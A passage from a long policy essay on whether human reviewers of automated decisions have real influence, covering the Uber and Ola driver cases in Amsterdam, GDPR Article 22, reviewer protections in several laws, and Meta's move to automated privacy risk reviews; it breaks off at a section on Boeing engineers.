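Both sets of figures cover very few denials. PBS News Hour reported an appeal rate of about 0.2% for the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, the same rate that the UnitedHealth complaint uses. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx refusals. A blind re-check of randomly chosen denials, like the one suggested earlier for telling two companies apart, would be a fairer test if an insurer's doctor and an outside doctor each decided every file. CMS already audits the contractors' decisions in WISeR, so it could run this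 test there without asking patients to appeal.

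## Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam, and the legal test for a real human decision

Laws such as California's SB 1120 require a clinician to make any decision to refuse coverage, but patients usually see only the clinician's signature. In Amsterdam, a group of Uber drivers persuaded judges to examine what the company's reviewers had done. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed each case. A district court accepted this in March 2021. Two years later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same review process and found that, for three of four drivers, Uber had not shown that it was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

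Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so drivers from other countries could sue it there. According to WageIndicator, the drivers in a related case had worked in Britain and belonged to a union, the ADCU. Other drivers sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain.

### The risk team in Kraków

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, Uber told the court that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output and to confirm or rule out fraud. The team was based in Kraków, Poland, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and Uber claimed that it investigated each case manually.

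On paper, this review was far better than the one former Cigna doctors described. Two people examined each case, had to look beyond the computer's findings, and could clear the driver. Uber also had good reason to check for fraud, since a driver who takes needless detours overcharges passengers.

The appeal judges wanted evidence that the review worked as described. Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the three decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures to show that the risk team spoke to drivers after a temporary block and used those conversations to decide whether to close their accounts.

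The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had intervened. Uber's message to this driver had also described the conduct behind the decision, while its messages to the other three gave no specific details.

An interview is fairly weak evidence of a real decision, because an employee who had already accepted the software's accusation could have conducted the same interview. Suppose Uber interviewed 1,000 flagged drivers and then closed all their accounts. The interviews might satisfy a court in each case even if they had no effect on any decision. A company could again comply only symbolically, by responding to the judgment with a five-minute call added to its procedure.

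Because the court based its decision on missing proof, the ruling does not show why the review was weak. The Kraków staff may have been short of time, trusted the software too much, or shared Uber's idea of what fraud looks like. They may even have investigated carefully, but Uber kept no records that could show it. The ruling is not evidence that their employer put pressure on them.

The Uber case shows why it matters who has to prove that a review was real. The district court had largely relied on Uber's description of its own procedure. According to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, the appeal court overturned the district court's finding on this point. Drivers cannot see the files, the protocols or the number of accounts that reviewers restore, so they would nearly always lose if they had to prove that a review was not real.

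### Article 22 and the fabricated human

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to the app ended the drivers' contracts with Uber and cut off their income from it, so the court readily accepted that the effects were serious enough. The dispute was about whether the decisions were based solely on automated processing.

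In guidelines from 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The guidelines, quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), state that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

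Hogan Lovells explain that, under the three exceptions to Article 22, a company may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene afterwards and can contest the decision. A company can therefore either admit that a machine decides and meet these conditions, or say that a human decides and avoid the article altogether. The second option is attractive if nobody checks what the human does.

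In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed a related way of avoiding the article, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

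After SCHUFA, who made a lending decision depends on how heavily the bank's loan officer relies on the score in practice, not just on whether an officer was involved. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, cites the audit and accepts that such agreement may reflect justified trust. Agreement rates are therefore as hard to interpret as override rates.

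In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify reviews without relying on such rates. In trivial monitoring, the weakest arrangement, a person can only stop the machine or let it continue. In endpoint action, the person makes one real choice after the machine has finished its work. In involved interaction, the person and the machine exchange information repeatedly, and the person's answers change what the machine does next. They interpret the SCHUFA case as endpoint action turning into trivial monitoring because people defer to the score. They argue that European law focuses too much on the last step, and they favour involved interaction.

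At Uber, involved interaction might mean that the software prompted an employee to say whether a closed road explained a detour before it labelled the trip suspicious. That could catch errors that a final check would miss. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility becomes harder to trace when a person and a machine have influenced each other many times. The employee would also be no less dependent on Uber, and one who shares the company's idea of a suspicious trip would apply it in every answer.

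### What the drivers won

The drivers mainly won a right to information. The Court of Appeal issued three judgments on 4 April 2023, two about Uber and one about Ola. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms worked.

Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help dishonest drivers evade them and competitors copy them. This is partly true, because a fraud rule is much less useful once people know the threshold. But Uber had refused to explain anything, and it did not argue that a complete refusal was proportionate. The court found that Uber had wrongly rejected three drivers' requests, but the fourth driver lost on this point too.

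The Ola case was about money as well as access to work. The drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola cabs drivers are employees* reports that the companies used such scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and pay. In 2021 the district court had already found that Ola made some deductions from drivers' earnings with no human involvement, and ordered it to explain the main criteria. Such an explanation is meant to let drivers check whether the company's use of their data is correct and lawful, according to a passage quoted by the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021).

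In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still had not complied with the order to explain itself. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) reports that Uber had to pay two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The initial sum is equal to 146 days of delay at that rate. These penalties were for withholding an explanation and did not compensate the drivers for a poor review.

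In April 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber did not appear, so the court gave a default judgment without hearing the company's evidence about its reviewers.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case came from a different group, 171 French drivers who had complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Uber's software had blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. In its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL attributes the breach to "the complete absence of human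 intervention".

Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation and says that the temporary blocks were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber also says it gave up the practices years ago (IO+, *Uber fined €825M*, 2026).

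The regulator's finding and the 2023 judgment partly concern different stages of the same process. A driver whom the software flagged as suspicious could lose income at once, before anyone in Kraków opened the file, and even an excellent reviewer could not give back the days already lost.

The authority found that there was no reviewer, so the fine does not settle how much a reviewer has to do. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to add one, and the cheapest way is to give an employee a long queue of cases. Whether this improves decisions depends on what the law requires of that employee.

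In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land (2026) notes that, under the proposal, a company could rely on a machine alone even if a human could have made the decision. Fewer companies would then need to claim that a human had decided, which might reduce the number of token reviews, but fewer people would get a review at all.

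### What other laws require of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving that date to December 2027 at the latest, as part of a wider delay that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) puts at a year to a year and a half.

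The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not list the qualities a reviewer needs, though ministers may define the phrase further. It lets companies automate many more decisions without a special justification, as long as they offer safeguards such as human review on request. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records.

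The British regulator's audit guidance is more demanding. In *Human review*, the ICO expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough time. They should also be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. Companies should log each override and the reason for it. These are audit expectations, and a company can try to comply with the law in another way.

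California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, a company that can show that a human really made the decision avoids other duties, including telling people about the system and letting some of them opt out.

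South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that screen loan applicants or job candidates. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems and intervene in them. Neither law describes in any detail the working conditions of the people who must do this.

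The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, deals with ride-hailing and delivery apps in particular. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively, with the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, which would cover Uber's temporary blocks. Article 10 also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

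| Rule | Competence | Authority | Time | Independence from the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | Yes, to change the decision | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, with training | Yes, to override or stop | Only "necessary support" | Not specified |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
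| ICO audit guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a manageable caseload | Yes, including reporting lines |
| California's rules | Yes, to interpret the output | Yes, to change the decision | Not specified | Not specified |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not specified | Supervision in general terms | Not specified | Not specified |
| Vietnam's AI law | Not specified | Ability to intervene | Not specified | Not specified |
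| Platform Work Directive | Yes, with training | Yes, to override | Sufficient staff | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

A condition left blank in the table may still matter legally. A court could decide, for example, that a reviewer with two seconds per case is not giving "meaningful" oversight under the GDPR. But if a rule names competence and authority without mentioning pressure from the employer, a company preparing for an audit will probably document only the first two.

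### Authority that employees are afraid to use

A Polish case shows that formal authority to overrule an algorithm can have little effect. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change a category but rarely did. They learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct the profiles "because the Ministry will check it". According to the EDPS paper, some local managers also discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

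Their employer was the state, but a company could easily do the same. A bank employee who understands a credit score, reads the rest of the file and has written permission to reverse a refusal meets California's three conditions, even if colleagues who reverse refusals tend to miss out on promotion. In the worked illustration, the law has raised the share of objections that succeed but has not changed the share of errors that the reviewer objects to.

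The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens paper covers this in more depth. It suggests that organisations ask whether reviewers face negative consequences for going against an algorithm, whether they must complete a minimum number of cases a day, and whether the company's culture affects their work. In one of its examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The paper also warns against training that encourages reviewers to adjust their decisions to suit the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers.

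These passages come from the draft of March 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the finished guidance that July, after the authority had consulted companies, public bodies and academics. The authority describes the guidance as practical help. A company could comply with a rule requiring it to answer all the questions even if its answers were private and bad.

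Employers should arguably keep some control over their reviewers, because a company is responsible for its reviewers' decisions and needs to be able to correct one who is careless or prejudiced. In the Commission's experiment, human judgement introduced discrimination into a fair system. The Dutch authority advises against punishing reviewers for mistakes, but does not want to exempt them from all consequences. It also warns that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from questioning the algorithm.

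A company could reconcile these aims by judging reviewers only on whether they were right, using blind re-checks of a sample of their cases. It could then discipline a reviewer who is often wrong in either direction, but would have no comparable excuse for disciplining one because too many drivers kept their accounts.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to closing the gap, though only for platform workers. If Uber disciplined a reviewer in Kraków for restoring a driver's account, the reviewer could invoke the directive. Invoking it against a bonus scheme that rewards speed or low fraud losses would be harder, because the reviewer would have to show that the scheme amounts to adverse treatment for overseeing decisions.

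### The data protection officer

European law already gives one group of employees, data protection officers, a more developed form of independence. Many companies and public bodies must appoint an officer to advise them on the GDPR, monitor their compliance and deal with the regulator. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct officers on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing them. Officers report directly to the highest level of management. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidance, a delayed promotion or a withheld benefit counts as a penalty, and even the threat of one can be enough.

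A similar rule at NaviHealth would have made it risky for the company to put a case manager on a performance plan for approving days that a patient needed. The officer still depends on the employer, who chooses and pays them, but the law tries to stop the employer from using that dependence to influence the officer's work.

In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice ruled that countries may give data protection officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, provided that this does not keep someone in the post who lacks the necessary abilities or fails to do the job. A German company had dismissed its officer after a few months, citing a reorganisation in which it would outsource the role. German law allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's work on data protection. The company objected that this went beyond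 the GDPR.

The case also shows that Article 38(3) gives limited protection on its own. It forbids dismissing the officer for performing their tasks, so an employer can cite a reorganisation instead, and the officer may then have to show that this was a pretext. Reviewers of automated decisions would face the same problem under the Platform Work Directive, at least in countries that do not add a rule like Germany's.

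*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents a company's employees. The Court held that a second position creates a conflict of interest if it involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, and left national courts to assess each case. By analogy, a company should not let the person who wrote its fraud rules review the accounts those rules flag. Separating these roles would remove one source of shared rationale, since people find it hard to see faults in their own work, but colleagues in the same department could still influence the reviewer.

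Data protection officers have no stop authority, and management may ignore their advice. But they are protected, while a loan reviewer who can reverse a refusal may have no protection at all. Extending the officers' safeguards to everyone who reviews individual cases would be a large step, because a company usually has only one such officer, while UnitedHealth has about 1,500 case managers for continuing stays alone. Many employers would object that they could no longer manage ordinary staff. Under *Leistritz*, however, even a data protection officer can lose the post for doing the job badly, which partly answers the objection.

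### Rules that assume the reviewer may fail

Job protection works only if the reviewer wants to object. The EDPS paper calls this condition "fitting intentions", a term from research by Sterz and colleagues, and it means that a person overseeing an AI system must be trying to reduce the risks to those affected. Pressure to save time, cut costs or increase profits can undermine this aim. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff processed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

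The supervisor's suggested remedies include clear roles, ethical training and a workplace culture of responsibility. These are sensible, but the company under review would provide all of them, and its trainers may pass on the rationale that the reviewer is supposed to question.

The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from a less hopeful assumption. He borrows an idea from democratic theory, institutionalised distrust, which holds that institutions earn trust by preparing for error and self-interest among the people who run them. Elections, courts and limited terms of office all work this way. Laux applies the idea to the overseers of AI, and the EDPS summarises his proposal in six principles:

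- Organisations justify their use of an automated system in a detailed report.
- Overseers serve for limited periods or rotate.
- Several people or bodies take part in oversight decisions.
- Each institution has a narrow mandate, so that none of them monopolises control.
- People can challenge the oversight in court.
- Organisations disclose how the oversight works and publish the results of tests of its performance.

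Uber's procedure already satisfied a version of the third principle, since two employees took part in each decision, but the worked illustration shows why that might achieve little. If two reviewers independently notice the relevant facts in 60% of wrong cases each, at least one will notice them in 84%. But if both regard the same half of the wrong decisions as correct, together they still cannot correct more than half. The second reviewer needs to come from a group that judges cases differently, such as a drivers' organisation or an outside panel.

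Rotation has a similar weakness when the replacements come from the same department. The company also loses reviewers who have learned which warning signs are unreliable. Rotation would probably work best for auditors and members of review panels, whom the EDPS gives as examples, and less well for staff who handle cases every day.

The last principle would have been the most useful in Amsterdam. Both the Dutch authority and the ICO recommend planting misleading results among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Uber could have created 100 fictitious drivers whose suspicious trips had innocent explanations, sent them to the Kraków team as ordinary fraud alerts, and counted how many the team cleared. Clearing 90 would have been far better evidence of a human decision than an interview with one driver. If the team had cleared only two, Uber would have learned that its review was failing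 before a court ruled on it.

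## Product risk reviews at Meta

At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviewers examine new features before launch. They check, for example, whether a feature exposes private data or puts children at risk. A single mistake can affect billions of people, whereas Uber's staff in Kraków decided about one driver at a time. Meta usually prefers a fast approval, because it wants to launch before its competitors do.

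### The 2019 order

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook (now Meta) of breaking an earlier privacy order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new duties, set out in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Meta must assess the privacy risks before it launches or changes any product, and record whether it approved the plan, rejected it or attached conditions. For riskier products, such as those that are for minors or use health data, it must also list the known safeguards it decided against and give its reasons.

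The order does not specify who must carry out the review, or even require a person to do it. Most of its protections concern more senior people.

Meta's board has a privacy committee made up of directors who do not work for the company. The committee approves management's choice of the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them. This resembles the protection data protection officers have under European law. Removing a committee member over privacy work done in good faith requires two-thirds of shareholders' votes, which the FTC (2019) noted is more than the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls.

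The committee's own powers are narrower. It can question management and dismiss a compliance officer, but Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) does not list a power to approve or block a product. Meta's earlier *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* left responsibility for privacy matters with management unless a rule specifically required the committee's approval. Management briefs the committee every quarter, and Meta may review several thousand products and features between briefings.

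The FTC said in its summary of the settlement that overseeing privacy would be the committee's "sole focus". Meta (2026) told shareholders that it had reorganised its board committees in 2025. Under the new charter, the directors who oversee privacy also oversee the company's accounts, tax policy, cybersecurity and generative AI. The order allowed Meta to give the privacy role to an existing committee, so the change does not look like a breach, but the directors now have much more to cover.

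The order also requires an outside assessor to examine the privacy programme every two years. Meta selects the firm, but the committee and the FTC must approve it, and Meta cannot dismiss it without the committee's consent. The assessor must not rely mainly on what managers say. These rules make it less dependent on Meta than an ordinary auditor is on its client, but it judges the programme as a whole and has no say over individual launches.

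Finally, Zuckerberg must certify each quarter that the programme complies, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. That gives him a personal reason to want the reviews to work. But he may rely on statements from his staff and on summaries of their reports, so he may never learn of a risk that reviewers miss.

### The assessor's findings and a proposed ban on launches

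The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported in July 2021. It called the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but found that it needed substantial further work, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The public version of the report omits most details of the gaps, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers had missed a risk or lost an argument about one. Meta told MLex that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information.

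In 2023, the FTC drew on the assessor's report to propose stricter terms in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. Under these terms, Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would give an outside firm something close to stop authority, but over every launch at once, so a gap would delay harmless improvements along with dangerous features. An assessor might also hesitate to report a gap if that would halt all of its client's launches.

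Meta disputes the FTC's power to impose such changes. The FTC addressed Meta's objections in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024), but the argument continued in court. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over the settlement.

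### Who could hold up a launch

Meta's *Privacy progress update* of October 2024 said the company was reviewing about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. Privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. Meta then carried out a technical review to check that engineers had built the safeguards the experts had asked for.

Reviewers could delay a feature, but they did not have full authority to stop it. Disputes with the product team went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to Zuckerberg, so the person responsible for the company's growth had the final say.

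The possibility of such a dispute may have helped reviewers anyway. A product manager who did not want to defend a feature in front of the chief executive might have accepted a safeguard early. It is hard to know how often this happened without a record of disputes and their outcomes. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021), an opinion essay by a computer scientist, gives a less encouraging example. Facebook's own research on how its algorithms spread extremism reached Zuckerberg, who, in Clyde's view, decided against adequate changes. The researchers had no power to make the company act on their findings.

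### The move to automated reviews

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Under the new process, a product team answers a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. Experts would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

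| Step | Earlier process | Process in the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risks | Privacy and risk experts | Software, in most cases |
| Sending a project to experts | Automatic | Mostly the product team's choice |
| Checking the safeguards | A technical review | Confirmation by the product team |

The choice of which projects go to experts matters most. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. NPR reported that Meta evaluated them partly on how quickly they launched products. Krieger said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". That would be symbolic compliance, and it would not require anyone to lie, because an engineer who sees a feature as routine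 will describe it that way in the questionnaire.

Privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, which cites the news site The Information. If so, even a reviewer who spotted a problem would have less power to act on it.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents NPR saw showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the whole account, complaining of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.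 Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

Meta also told NPR that it audits the automated decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,800 projects in a month carry a serious risk that no existing rule covers, and that product teams refer 70 of them to experts. The software handles the other 30, along with 1,700 ordinary projects. If auditors re-check a random 5% of those 1,730 decisions, they would see one or two of the 30 in a month and about 18 over a year. That should be enough to reveal a flaw in the questionnaire, but most of the features would have launched by then.

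There is still a reasonable case for automation. The FTC alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. The intended design was safe, so experts in a meeting would probably have approved it, while software that scans the code might have found the errors. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, though she wanted humans to check the systems. A product manager also can't pressure software the way they can pressure a colleague who hopes for a promotion.

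The campaign group EPIC went further than asking for checks, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately assess these risks, which involve both technology and society. A blind comparison of the AI's decisions with those of outside experts would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

### The review teams through 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The article quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that Meta was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process and did not "need as many roles". His memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. But the cuts may have fallen mostly on administrative work.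 GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists programme managers and shared services among the affected roles, and Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine processes.

By March 2026 the new arrangement was in place. Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI usually does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy and focus on the most novel and important cases. The software also fills in forms that used to take experts hours. Protti wanted a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". Checking a finished assessment can lead to automation bias, although the experts may also have more time for each difficult case.

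In August 2026, Meta's *Privacy progress update* reported an average of 1,800 reviews a month, 50% more than in 2024. Meta now writes hundreds of reusable requirements, such as a deadline for deleting data when a user asks. Senior experts decide cases that the requirements don't cover, and Meta turns their decisions into new requirements. The update's section on risk review no longer mentions taking disputes to the chief executive, though Meta may still allow this.

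Reusing decisions gives the senior experts more influence. If they get a difficult case right, thousands of later projects benefit, including those whose engineers never thought about the risk. But if they agree with Meta's rationale for collecting a certain kind of data, the software will apply it to every project, and no reviewer further down will have a chance to object.

Meta made larger cuts in 2026, but published figures do not show how many risk reviewers lost their jobs. *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company cut its workforce by 10% in May. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents performed worse than it had hoped.

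Better evidence about automation exists for content moderation, where staff decide whether posts break the rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts what Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026: some moderation teams had shrunk by a third or a half, and the AI handled nuance badly. Meta replied that in its latest tests, newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Neither the complaints nor the test results apply easily to product risk reviews, because moderators and their software apply written rules, while a person reviewing a new feature may have to recognise a harm that no rule yet covers.

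Staff who notice such a harm have gained another way to report it. Under settlement terms in Meta's *Exhibit A Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), a board committee must receive a quarterly summary of the privacy issues employees raise through the company's whistleblower hotline. Employees can report anonymously, which helps those who fear for their careers, but a quarterly summary will usually arrive too late to stop a launch.

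### How privacy staff come to share the company's view

Meta trains all its staff in privacy and places privacy specialists inside product groups. Specialists who sit with engineers can raise problems early, but they also spend their days with people who want to launch features, and may gradually come to see those features as their colleagues do. Researchers who interviewed privacy and ethics staff across the technology industry described how this happens, though they did not measure how often Meta's reviewers approve harmful features.

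For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman interviewed scores of technology employees and studied internal company documents. Two years earlier, he had predicted that companies would adapt procedures to serve their own interests, and the interviews gave him a fuller account of how they do it. Companies influence how their employees understand privacy. Many of the people he met thought of it mainly as telling users about data collection and giving them a choice. A reviewer who defines privacy this way can sincerely approve a feature that collects far more data than it needs because it has a clear consent screen. Waldman found that even employees who considered themselves privacy advocates often helped their companies collect more data without realising it.

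This is the clearest description of a shared rationale in the cases so far, because it concerns reviewers' beliefs rather than their fears. But it is also an interpretation by a critic of the industry. Some employees may define privacy as notice and choice because much of American privacy law does, and an outside reviewer with the same legal training might approve the same feature.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed a related group, the "ethics owners" whose job is to deal with ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. Their colleagues broadly believed that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve most problems, and that ethics must be compatible with profit. The ethics owners had to present their concerns in those terms to get anything done. A checklist or a software tool is easy to present that way,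 but a recommendation to abandon a profitable product is not, so a reviewer who wants to stay useful may stop making it. Reviewers may at first hold back such recommendations as a tactic, and after some years come to believe they are unwarranted.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found less agreement between staff and employer in its interviews with technology workers responsible for AI ethics. The interviewees kept their own view of what was wrong, but they struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express ethical harm in the metrics that determined colleagues' goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. In the terms of the worked illustration, these workers recognised errors but found it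 risky to object and hard to prevail.

Both problems could exist in one company. An employee who objects repeatedly and gets nowhere may leave, leaving behind people who agree with the company or have learned to keep quiet. Meta's layoffs and reorganisations could speed this up, though no one has shown that they did. Meta says that privacy is now a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations. That would address one of the obstacles Ali and colleagues describe, if privacy counts enough relative to launching quickly.

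### Privacy officers who gained influence

The best evidence that reviewers inside companies can influence decisions comes from *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found that officers in the United States and Germany had real influence, with access to top management and staff in the business units, and took part early in decisions about products.

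Bamberger and Mulligan argue that vague rules helped give the American officers their influence, which is almost the reverse of Edelman's account of discrimination law, where vague rules led to symbolic compliance. In their view, the FTC's broad and uncertain power to punish unfair practices made companies nervous, as did laws that forced them to disclose data breaches. Managers could not satisfy the regulator with a checklist, because nobody knew exactly what it would object to next. They needed someone who could predict how the public and the FTC would react, so they gave that person's advice more weight. On this account, an inside reviewer's influence depends partly on how much the company fears people outside it.

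Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a strong reputation in their field, so their interviews probably show what is possible more than what is typical. The officers were also describing their own importance. But in an earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other people who build products, and found that they understood privacy narrowly and that it barely affected their designs. Both accounts can be true, because a privacy officer can have the chief executive's attention while engineers several levels below work as they did before.

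If Waldman is right about engineers, Meta's 2025 plan gave more of the decision to the group least likely to recognise a privacy problem. The company's best answer is that its software now passes senior experts' judgement on to those engineers, which the officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study could not do. The outside assessor could test that answer by giving features that engineers had classed as routine to privacy experts outside Meta and counting how many they would have sent for a full review.

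## Boeing engineers who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf

Meta's reviewers answer to Meta, but in American aviation some of a manufacturer's employees act for the government. When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA delegates much of this work to Boeing engineers, who approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. The law requires them to do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays their salaries.

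### Who appoints and supervises them

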